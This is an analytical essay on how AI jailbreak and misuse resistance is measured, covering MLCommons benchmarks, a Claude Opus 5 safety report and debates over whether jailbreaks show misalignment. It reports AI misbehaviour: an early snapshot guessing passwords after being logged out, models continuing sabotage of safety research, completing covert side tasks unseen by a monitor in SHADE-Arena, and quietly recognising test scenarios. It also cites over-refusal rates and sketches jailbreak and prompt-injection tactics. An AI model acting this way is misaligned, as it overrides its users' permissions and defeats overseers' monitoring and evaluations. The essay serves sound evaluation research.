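But the judge's error rates can't have been the same in both conditions. At the published rates, a system that never gave a violating answer would score 70.3%, yet the average on plain requests was 79.89%, so the judge's false-alarm rate on those requests must have been lower than the published one. Any extra false alarms under attack would widen the gap between the two scores even if the systems behaved the same.

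The judge marked 39.9% of answers under attack as violating. If the published rates hold for the disguised requests, the equation gives a true share of 19.2%. The true gap then depends on how often the judge erred on plain requests, as three possible cases show.

| Judge's errors on plain requests | True violating share, plain requests | True violating share, under attack | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
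| None | 20.1% | 19.2% | −0.9 points |
| Misses 17.1%, wrongly flags 9.0% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 4.2 points |
| Misses 17.1%, wrongly flags 20.1% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 19.2 points |

The 9.0% in the middle row comes from the image test, where the same model, with different instructions, judged answers to unaltered requests. Nobody knows whether that figure applies to text. The published error rates also come from a small sample that may not resemble the answers of the 39 systems, so the calculation can't show that the attacks had little effect. Nearly every tactic lowered at least one system's score by more than 30 points, which is more than false alarms at the average rate could cause alone. The average gap of 20 points is reported to two decimal places, but it is much less certain than that precision implies.

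Goel and colleagues argue that grading against a reference system compensates for much of the judge's noise. It can if the judge makes the same mistakes on every system and in both conditions. But the boundary between Good and Fair is 23.1% for both plain and disguised requests. With a false alarm rate of 29.7%, a system that resisted every attack would be graded Fair.

They also suggest that companies set a maximum resilience gap for each hazard before they release a system. But MLCommons describes the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" in the benchmark's FAQ, so it seems better not to base release decisions on the gap yet.

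### Two separate characteristics?

Goel and colleagues treat safety and jailbreak resistance as independent characteristics of a system. They argue that people often consider resistance to attack separately from "core alignment", and that a system can be strong in one but not the other.

Publishing both scores addresses much of Schwinn and colleagues' complaint that jailbreak benchmarks mix alignment with robustness. But the gap between the scores is misleading on its own. A system that falls from 65% acceptable answers to 60% under attack has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 75%, yet it is worse in both conditions. In the actual results, sexual content has the smallest gap of the twelve hazards and also the lowest score under attack.

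The gap can also be small when many answers change. If a tactic turns 100 acceptable answers into violating ones and 100 violating answers into acceptable ones, the gap is zero. Goel and colleagues propose counting the changes in each direction. They regard many changes in both directions as a sign that the two characteristics are independent, but such changes might equally mean that a system didn't understand the disguised requests or the judge didn't understand the answers.

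### An average is not a risk

Goel and colleagues say their grades don't assess risk, because "the attacker only needs to succeed once". They add that any number of violating answers above zero could count as nearly the same level of risk.

Suppose two systems are each tested on 100 requests, with the same 20 tactics tried on every request. On the first system, exactly one tactic works for each request. On the second, all 20 tactics work for five requests and none work for the other 95. Both systems give violating answers 5% of the time, so they get the same grade. But an attacker who tries every tactic will get a harmful answer to all 100 requests from the first system and to only five from the second. MLCommons records the result of every tactic on every request, so it could also report the share of requests for which at least one tactic works.

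The average also depends on which tactics are on the list. In the 2025 test, the two strongest had a large effect on most systems and the weakest had almost none, but all counted equally. Adding more weak tactics would shrink the gap without making any system safer, because a real attacker would stop using the weak ones.

All the tactics were already public, and each consisted of a single message. Goel and colleagues left out attacks that use optimisation to find an effective wording, and didn't let the attacker revise a prompt after a refusal. The benchmark is therefore a weaker security test than the adaptive attacks that defeated circuit breakers. MLCommons keeps secret which tactics it used so that developers can't train against them, but it took the underlying requests from the public practice set. A developer who had trained on those requests would probably improve its score on the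 plain requests more than its score under attack, which would widen the gap between the two.

### The 2026 versions

MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for early 2026. In February it published a method for classifying attacks, without results. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explained in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that they had not yet checked the judge's reliability for each type of attack. An average error rate could hide a type that the judge consistently got wrong, and they thought publishing scores before checking this might mislead people.

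*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), released in October, tested eight models with 264 requests, this time naming the models, and reported results for eleven attacks. It dropped specialised advice from the list of hazards. The safety standard allows a system to give such advice if it adds a disclaimer, and someone who uses a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers. A failure that matters for an ordinary user may therefore not matter in a security test.

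The team also chose the requests differently. A request qualified only if at least two of twelve screening models answered it unsafely, and the team favoured those that most of the other models had handled safely. Two people then picked the requests that were clearest and easiest to disguise. This selection makes sense for a jailbreak test, which needs some safe behaviour to break, but the score on plain requests no longer measures how a system handles a hazard in general.

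Violating answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap was previously about 20 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer violating answers under attack than on plain requests, which no text system had done in 2025.

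Under attack, the rate of violating answers rose most for the hazards that models had handled best in plain form. It rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. Sexual content was again the outlier, with its rate falling from 20.31% to 17.67%. A buyer who looked only at the plain results would see large differences between hazards, most of which disappear under attack.

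The new judge is a group of models that works in stages. It looks for a refusal, decodes the answer if necessary, and then scores it from 0 to 2 on legitimisation (how far it treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable) and enablement (how much practical help it gives). For most hazards, a score of 2 on either makes the answer violating. The separate scores could show how many successful attacks were empty jailbreaks, but the published rates don't show this because a 2 on either score is enough.

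On 859 answers that people had labelled, this judge missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. Those rates can't apply to the main test, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of the answers under attack, and it flagged only 18.65%. The labelled answers must have been harder or otherwise different, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on which were violating, but only one person labelled the rest.

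Maple and colleagues can't yet explain why some models did better under attack. These models may not have understood the disguised requests, or the judge may not have understood their answers. The models may also have learned to recognise jailbreaks by their form and refuse them regardless of content, as Claude v1.3 apparently did with role play. That would defend well against known attacks but reveal little about whether a model can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

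Testing for this requires harmless requests, which neither half of AILuminate's comparison includes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published in December by a company that compares AI models, includes them. It combines four public tests with its own test of common jailbreak techniques, and rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But it merges the results into a single index, so two models can get the same score even if one is weak against attackers and the other refuses too much.

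## Claude Opus 5: one behaviour measured in several chapters of a safety report

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, together with a safety report called the *System Card* (2026). The report runs to more than 190 pages, and four of its chapters deal with whether the model helps people do harm. Unlike in AILuminate, the requests, the judges, the unit of measurement and the parts of the system under test all change from chapter to chapter.

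| Part of the report | Who seeks the harmful help | What the testers left switched on | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: robustness of safeguards | An automated attacker and hired testers | The model and its filters | Hired testers completed one example task in about 116 hours |
| Harmful requests | Someone who asks outright, or a simulated user who steers the conversation | The model, with or without the standing instructions used on claude.ai | 96.34% or 98.54% of answers to single requests were harmless |
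| Malicious use of agents | Someone who gives an agent a harmful task | The model and its tools | 89.00% refused in coding, 93.75% in computer use |
| Prompt injection | A third party who hides instructions in what the agent reads | The model, in some tests with filters | 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts |
| Automated behavioural audit | Simulated users, developers and other AI systems | The model, with filters in one rerun | Less cooperation with misuse than any other model tested |

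The report's use of the word "safeguards" is confusing. Early on, Anthropic states that its tests include safeguards unless it notes otherwise, and contrasts this with a "helpful-only" version of the model that has none. Here the word seems to cover the model's harmlessness training. In later chapters, the researchers test the trained model "without safeguards", meaning without the filters and monitoring around it. A reader who relied on the early statement could easily credit the filters with results that the model achieved without them.

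### Attackers against the filters

Opus 5's cybersecurity filters follow the two-stage design of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a full classifier. Anthropic tested the filters with an automated attacker, a helpful-only model told to imitate a human red-teamer. The attacker can call Opus 5 up to 400 times per task. It is told when the filters block it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

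Every task has a concrete goal inside an isolated computer environment, such as encrypting a victim's files in a simulated ransomware attack, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful enough, which removes most of the grading problems in jailbreak benchmarks. The attacker rarely succeeded against Opus 5, and did about as badly against Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same filters.

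Three outside companies then tried a set of example tasks. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task, but its prompts were so specific to that task that its method probably won't work on others. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours without success. Gray Swan, which also developed circuit breakers, ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts per task and completed none. The one completed task counts as a break by the standard of Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic used its own jailbreak severity scale and found no evidence of a jailbreak at the critical level.

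Human testers put in about a fifteenth of the effort that participants had put into testing the final design of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The outside testing of Opus 5 is therefore better read as a check that the filters still work on a new model than as a new estimate of how much effort it takes to beat them.

The tests also used an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, a copy saved during training. Anthropic argues that this hardly matters because the safeguards work much the same way on every snapshot. That is reasonable when most of the protection comes from the filters, although further training might change the activations that the probe reads. The same argument would fail for a test of dispositions, which can change between snapshots. In the alignment chapter, the researchers report that earlier snapshots were more condescending than the final model, and that one guessed passwords after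 being accidentally logged out of a service.

### Harmful requests without the filters

The next chapter covers tests run without the filters. Anthropic sent each model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of answers that did not help with the harm. It ran the test once through the API, the interface for software developers, with no standing instructions, and once with the instructions it uses on its consumer site, claude.ai. To measure over-refusal, it also sent harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects.

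| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Opus 4.8, its predecessor | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered |

On the API, Opus 5 has the lowest harmless response rate of the five models. Its rate of harmful answers was 3.66%, compared with 2.54% for Opus 4.8, which is an increase of 1.12 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms.

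The table also provides a check on how much these scores vary by chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that models of this class come in two forms that differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should therefore score the same when the filters are off, and their scores are within 0.15 points of each other. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more than seven times that difference, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

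Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refuse even fewer harmless requests than Opus 5 and still give fewer harmful answers, which suggests that Opus 5 doesn't let more harmful requests through simply because it refuses fewer harmless ones. The over-refusal figure of 0.09% doesn't cover everything a customer would experience, because it leaves out cases where a programmer's legitimate security work trips the filters. The cyber chapter charts those cases separately and shows that Opus 5's filters block much less defensive work than Fable 5's.

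The chapter also covers long conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful, following a persona, an aim and a set of tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. This is effectively an attack, very similar to the multi-turn jailbreaks that defeated circuit breakers, but Anthropic reports the results under harmlessness, as the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. On child safety, Opus 5 scored 86% through the API, the lowest of the five models, and 99% on claude.ai, the highest of the four offered there. The margins of error are wide, at four and two points respectively, but the comparison suggests that a page of instructions can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

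### Harmful tasks for agents

Agents can take harmful actions as well as describe them. To test Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic used 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 that sound alarming but are permitted, such as scanning a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times without the production filters. In a second test, Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a simulated desktop computer.

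| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests carried out | Harmful desktop tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |

Opus 5 ranks last in the coding test and first in the desktop test, although both tests are in the same chapter and define success the same way. In coding, it differs from Opus 4.8 by only 0.42 percentage points, or fewer than three of 610 runs. The desktop gap is about 13 of 112 tasks. Most of that gain came on tasks that involved compiling information about private individuals or forging documents, so a different selection of tasks could have produced a much smaller gain.

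Other tests in the report assume that the model cooperates. A simulation of a covert influence campaign on social media uses the helpful-only version of Opus 5 to measure how well the model could run such a campaign if it were willing. That version scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the normally trained model refused to take part. In SHADE-Arena, part of the alignment chapter, the researchers instruct the trained model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 5 managed this in 4–5% of attempts under realistic conditions. Doing what the user asks would be a failure in the Claude Code test, but SHADE-Arena assumes it in order to measure whether the model could evade oversight.

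### Instructions hidden by a third party

In a prompt injection test, the user is the victim, and the agent fails if it obeys the planted instruction, for example by leaking the user's private data. A model could refuse every harmful request from a user and still fail this test by mistaking an injection for a legitimate instruction. Mythos 5 gave harmless answers to 97.09% of harmful requests, yet injections written by professional red-teamers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against it while it browsed the web.

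To compare its models with other companies' models, Anthropic used a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several partners, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios and includes 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that worked on several models. The table gives an attacker's chance of succeeding in one attempt and within 15 attempts. The middle column shows what the 15-attempt figure would be if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

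| Model | One attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The reported figures are all lower than the prediction. Rounding explains part of the difference for Opus 5. If its true rate for one attempt were 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, the prediction would be 2.2%. For Opus 4.8, the same correction lowers the prediction only to 6.5%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it makes almost no difference.

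The likely reason is that successes are concentrated in some cases. Suppose that 11% of cases against Opus 4.8 have a 4.6% chance of success per attempt, and the other 89% have none. The average success rate per attempt is then 0.5%. After 15 attempts, an attacker has succeeded in about half of the vulnerable cases, or 5.5% of all cases. For Opus 5, a vulnerable share of 3.3% with a 6.1% chance per attempt gives both published figures. These are only the simplest numbers that fit. Anthropic describes the result as the probability of finding a successful attack within 15 attempts but gives no formula, so an outsider can't tell whether the variation lies between scenarios, between attacks or both. Drawing 15 different attacks from a limited pool would not explain the shortfall, because avoiding repeats raises the chance of a success.

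Other tables in the same chapter show the bunching directly. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 14 desktop scenarios. It succeeded against Opus 5 without filters in 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%). If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the successes would have come from about nine of them, but all 15 came from one. In 40 coding scenarios the success rate was 0.56%, and the successes came from 13 scenarios, compared with the 27 expected if all had been equally vulnerable. A company that deploys Opus 5 would therefore learn little from the average and would need to know whether its product resembles the vulnerable scenarios.

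Opus 5 was more robust than every other model Anthropic tested on the benchmark, although the benchmark is only a static test. Attacks on Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The set-up may have disadvantaged Claude, because the researchers removed its extra filters but tested other companies' models through public interfaces that may have had filters.

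The report lists the Shade tests under the heading of adaptive attackers. In the coding version, however, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios with an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the new ones, so the test of Opus 5 was closer to a static one than the heading implies. If Opus 4.8, whose rate was 7.03%, was among the earlier models, the test might also exaggerate Opus 5's improvement over it. Earlier system cards included a live contest in which people attacked the newest model, but the contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when Anthropic published the report.

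Filters help here too. In 129 browsing scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without filters and never with Anthropic's strongest set, which checks both what the agent reads and what it is about to do. Because successful attacks cluster by scenario, it is safer to treat each scenario as one trial, which gives 129 trials rather than 1,290. With no successful attacks in 129 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios.

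### The automated audit

For the alignment chapter, Anthropic had one AI system investigate another. The investigator model works from about 1,600 scenarios, most written by hand, including attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model under study to misbehave unprompted, and routine work. It reads a scenario and acts it out with that model. It can write the standing instructions, play the user, make up the results of software tools, write the model's earlier replies, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the model under study works on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code.

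Each scenario is run twice, for about 3,200 investigations per model. A judge then scores each investigation out of 10 on several dozen measures, including "cooperation with human misuse" and narrower ones for fraud, several kinds of weapon, controlled drugs and cyberattacks. For Opus 5, the investigators were Mythos and a helpful-only Opus 4.8, and the judge was Mythos 5. Two of the models being compared, or versions of them, therefore also served as investigators or judge, and it's hard to say which way that might have biased the scores.

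Anthropic charts the scores and states in the text that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. The researchers point out that the size of a score means little. The judge applies every measure to every investigation, so even a session about personal finance gets a score for biological weapons, and the average depends on how many scenarios offer a chance to misbehave. The scores are useful for ranking models on the same list of scenarios, but they can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers like the 3.66% in the chapter on harmful requests.

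Outside contractors tried to break through the filters in the cyber chapter, whereas in this chapter the UK AI Security Institute tested the model without filters to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research unprompted. It never did. The institute also gave models the record of a session in which they had apparently begun such sabotage, and let them go on. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases (0.1%), compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Mythos 5.

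### Why the rankings disagree

The table ranks four models on each test, from least to most harmful behaviour. All results are without filters, and the prompt injection results are with extended reasoning switched on.

| Test | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, API | Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 |
| Malicious coding requests | Sonnet 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Harmful desktop tasks | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 |
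| Prompt injection, benchmark | Opus 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 |
| Prompt injection, browsing | Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 |
| Cooperation with misuse, audit | Opus 5 ahead of the other three |

Prompt injection unsurprisingly gives a different order, since it tests a different weakness. The conflict between the top and bottom rows is more puzzling, because both tests concern people who ask a model for harmful help.

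Anthropic does not explain the conflict, but it attributes the first result, the lower harmless rate, mainly to questions about illegal substances and disordered eating. Opus 5 sometimes gave more practical detail than a harm-reduction answer should contain, such as numerical targets tailored to a user with an eating disorder. Anthropic's experts also noticed that failures in several areas clustered in requests presented as fiction, role play or a mock-up.

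One possible reason for the conflict, inferred from the methods, is that the tests covered different subjects. Anthropic groups 20 measures under harmful behaviour and misuse, but none of them covers eating disorders, and someone who asks for a dangerous weight target is more a vulnerable person than a misuser. This explanation fits drugs less easily, because the audit has a measure for help with making controlled substances and Opus 5 did not get significantly worse on it. But advice meant to reduce harm is usually about taking drugs rather than making them, so the two tests may have covered different questions.

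The scoring could matter just as much. The single-request test counts an answer as harmless or not, while the audit's judge can score a grave lapse higher than a mild one. Suppose one model gives seriously harmful help, rated 8, to one request in 100, another gives slightly too much detail, rated 2, to three in 100, and all other answers get 0. The second model has a worse harmless rate (97% against 99%) but a lower, and therefore better, average score (0.06 against 0.08). Anthropic describes Opus 5's failures as answers with somewhat too much detail, which fits the second model well.

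The investigator also has many turns to reveal what the imaginary user wants. When Anthropic's testers asked Opus 5 about the tactics of people who groom children, it assumed a good motive and gave detailed research, but refused as bad intent became clearer in later turns. A model that behaves this way would do worse on single ambiguous requests than in long investigations. Anthropic could test these explanations with little extra work by having the audit's judge score the answers to the single requests.

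Another possibility is that Opus 5 noticed that the simulated misusers were not real. During the audit, it referred less often to being tested than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic doesn't know why. A tool that translates internal activations into short descriptions showed that an early snapshot sometimes classified users or scenarios as attempts at manipulation without mentioning this in its output, mostly in audit sessions. The researchers had selected those transcripts because something in them looked concerning, so the results don't show how common this is. In the UK institute's tests, Opus 5 distinguished real records from synthetic copies with 95% accuracy when asked, compared with 86% for Opus 4.8.

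### A filter that lowers the alignment score

Customers use Opus 5 with filters. When the filters flag a request, the system either ends the conversation or hands the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore repeated part of the audit on the complete system, with about 1,000 investigations per model. Several scores got worse, including the one for forbidden cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 is more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse, so handing it the most suspicious requests raises the system's average level of cooperation with misuse.

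Anthropic still considers the complete system safer, because Opus 4.8 can do less damage. The company's capability tests show roughly when that holds. With filters off, Opus 5 produced a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 52.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If Opus 4.8 agreed to twice as many such requests as Opus 5, it would still produce about a third as many working exploits. For partial progress towards an exploit, the figures are 87.2% and 68.8%, so with the same doubling the older model would do more harm. Handing over to Opus 4.8 therefore makes sense for the hardest attacks, but less so for work that both models can do. Blocking the conversation avoids this problem but interrupts legitimate users more often.

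The researchers note that at such low scores the measure mostly reflects how willing a model is to help, not how useful its help would be to an attacker. Willingness is a sensible thing to measure in an alignment chapter, but a security team that used the same score to decide whether to keep the filters could be led to remove them.

### The layout before and after Opus 5

Anthropic already listed model safeguards and agentic safety as separate kinds of test in its report on Claude Opus 4.5, and it kept cybersecurity apart from harmlessness in its report on Opus 4.8. Other companies divide the material differently. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, an older model, gives hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) a numbered section, as the headings in Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* show, while Anthropic puts them under honesty in the alignment chapter. Mowshowitz also complains that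 OpenAI scores answers about mental health only by whether they broke its policy, not by whether they helped the user. The same false or unhelpful answer can therefore count as evidence about alignment in one company's report and about accuracy or compliance in another's.

The results in Anthropic's chapters conflicted again two months after Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5's, again mainly because of questions about illegal substances. As a coding and desktop agent, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks more often than any other model tested and refused malicious ones least often. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit scores of any model to date. The harmless response rate has now fallen in two consecutive releases while audit results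 improved. This is harder to attribute to chance in the test set than a single drop would be, and it suggests that the tests respond to different things, perhaps because Anthropic is training its models to give fuller answers on sensitive subjects.

The two audits' scores can't be compared directly because the list of scenarios had grown to roughly 2,000 by the later audit, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

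Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as one model with different safeguards. The section numbers cited in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) match those for Opus 5, with cybersecurity in chapter 3, harmful requests in 4, agents and prompt injection in 5, and alignment, including the audit, in 6. The audit section adds a part, not in the Opus 5 report, on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to the public registries from which programmers download software. This is a security matter when a person does it, but Anthropic files it under alignment because here the model may do it.

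## Is a jailbreak a failure of values or a breach of security?

Suppose a person talks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The developer could conclude that training gave the model the wrong goal, in which case the training has to change. Or the developer could conclude that the person got past a defence, in which case a better filter may be enough, without changing the model.

### Did the model learn the wrong rule?

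*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the goal is wrong. Inner misalignment means that a model trained towards one goal has learned a different one, which happened to produce the same behaviour during training. The argument has three premises:

- The training signal was right. Nobody who rated answers marked a recipe for sarin as a good one.
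- The model knows that such a request is harmful, even while it complies.
- Cheap tricks, such as translating the request or putting it in the past tense, still work on the model, though they wouldn't fool a person who understood the rule.

If all three hold, the model learned something narrower than the rule against helping people cause serious harm, though it matched the rule on the training examples. The author also treats this as evidence against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will easily pick up human values because their training data is full of them. A rule this simple, which companies have spent years reinforcing, should have been one of the easiest to teach.

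The first premise is weaker than it seems because the same training in which raters rejected recipes for sarin also rewarded the model for following instructions. Wei and colleagues traced many jailbreaks to requests that put following instructions in conflict with refusing harmful requests, so some of the fault may lie in what developers rewarded.

The second premise is the most disputed. Microsoft's experiments on versions of Llama 3 gave mixed evidence, because probes detected harmful text in a single turn but mostly missed it when a conversation had led up to it gradually.

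Commenters on the post doubted the premise for a different reason. One compared a jailbroken model to the boy in the novel *Ender's Game*, who destroys a planet because he believes he is playing a simulation. Another replied that the boy doesn't know he is doing harm, while a jailbroken model does. But many jailbreaks work by changing the apparent facts. In a well-known example, the user claims that their late grandmother used to recite the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If that were true, repeating the recipe would do little further harm, so a model that believes the story is showing gullibility rather than bad values. An appeal to special circumstances might not work at all on a model that had learned no moral rules. But this explanation doesn't cover jailbreaks made of apparent gibberish, which give the model no false belief that would justify complying.

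One commenter objected to treating the model as a single agent. On this view, a language model can play many characters, and only the characters have values, so it makes no sense to ask whether the model itself is aligned. A jailbreak that gets the model to play an assistant without rules leaves the usual assistant's values intact. A reply in the same thread pointed out that the safety of the whole model is what matters. For alignment by default to hold, it would have to be easy both to give the assistant good values and to stop people from replacing it with another character. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second condition but weaker evidence against the first, because only some of them work without a change of character.

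### A defect that image classifiers have too

The competing explanation is that jailbreaks are adversarial examples, inputs tuned to make a neural network give a wrong output. A slightly altered photograph can make an image classifier give the wrong label, even though the classifier has no values that could be at fault. If language models fail for the same reason, jailbreaks reveal a general weakness of neural networks and very little about a particular model's values.

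In 2023, Carlini and colleagues attacked chat models with altered images. These attacks fit this account well because the changed pixels gave the models no story, excuse or character to play.

People sometimes read too much into the existence of such inputs. One commenter in the LessWrong thread cited a theorem as proof that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can make that behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another pointed out that the correct password defeats any password system, yet the system is secure if finding the password takes too much effort.

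The comparison with images fits plain-language tricks less well. Translating a request changes it noticeably but keeps its meaning, so the failure looks more like the gaps in refusal training that Wei and colleagues described. In a footnote, the post rejects the robustness explanation because models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. That argument again depends on the second premise.

Even where a jailbreak resembles a security breach, the resemblance doesn't show that the model's values are sound. The neural network computes its own disposition to refuse, and if a few odd tokens can switch that disposition off, it is unreliable, whatever the cause. But a jailbreak can't show that the model has a rival goal that it would pursue if left alone.

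### Practice for a harder problem

Some people accept that jailbreaks are adversarial examples and still think alignment researchers should work on them. One reason is that a system that cared about people's wellbeing would need some internal measure of it. A capable system might find a state of the world that scores very highly on that measure but contains no people, which would be an adversarial example the system had found for itself. Another reason is that researchers have known about adversarial examples for many years but have found few ways to deal with them besides training on more of them. A real solution would probably need a new idea, which might be useful elsewhere.

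Sceptics reply that plenty of hard problems are poor practice for alignment. Learning to solve olympiad mathematics, for instance, has not made models better aligned. They also argue that a method that protects today's language models might not work on more advanced systems, and that a more robust reward would not help if the model had already learned to pursue something else. Defenders answer that scaling up known methods was mostly enough to solve olympiad mathematics but has not so far been enough for robustness, and that partial progress is still worth having.

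The methods in earlier sections give both sides some support. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI first tested mainly on jailbreaks, later also reduced covert behaviour when used with a different policy. Constitutional classifiers made jailbreaks harder without changing the guarded model. They protect people, but developers can't learn from them how to give a model reliable goals. Preventing jailbreaks is therefore useful practice for alignment only if researchers rule out solutions that leave the model unchanged.

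### Aligning a model with the attacker

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as doing the same kind of work as the developer. Inference-time alignment steers a model's output while it runs, without changing its weights, for example by generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest on a reward. An attacker can use the same method with a reward that favors harmful answers.

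The standard mathematics of preference training shows how closely the two match. The developer rewards good answers and penalises drift from the original model, as Bai and colleagues did. Let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) the reward and λ the weight of the penalty. Ideal training would produce a model with

p_safe(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

An attacker who starts from that model, with a reward a(y) and a penalty weight μ, would ideally reach

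p_attack(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ + a(y)/μ).

If the attacker wants exactly the opposite of what the developer wanted (a = −r) and pushes equally hard (μ = λ), the two terms cancel, and the model behaves as it did before safety training. Real attackers can only approximate this, because they can change the prompt and choose among answers but can't directly set the probabilities of the model's answers. Beetham and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible jailbreak as it uses more computation.

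This helps explain how safety training can have a real effect that an attacker can still reverse, but it doesn't settle who or what is at fault. An honest user who asks for a shorter answer also steers the model towards their own objective, so somebody still has to decide which objectives a model should resist.

### What the model cannot know

These arguments assume that a better model would have refused. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that the model often lacks the information it would need to do so. A phishing email may simply ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline, as ordinary work emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model is never shown, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, a model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise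 true news stories for a propagandist who adds misleading context later. Neither person needs a jailbreak, and giving the model better values or making it more robust would not stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, such as in email scanners, and would use red-teaming mainly for early warning of what attackers can now do.

They limit the claim mostly to misuse and allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A short reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between the two. The argument is also weaker for agents, because an agent that writes the email, builds the attachment and sends both has much of the context that a chatbot lacks.

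*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. A jailbreak that leads to harm involves both, since someone manipulates the model and its answer then helps to hurt somebody else. Khlaaf would therefore begin with a list of hazards and count attacks among them, because threat modelling alone would miss the harm that a system does while working as intended.

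Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement and still force another driver to brake hard, so it needs a separate safety requirement that limits how sharply other road users have to react. Khlaaf likens alignment to the lane requirement because it describes what people want the system to do. She also thinks AI researchers misuse the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. Probing a language model for harmful answers is closer to stress testing.

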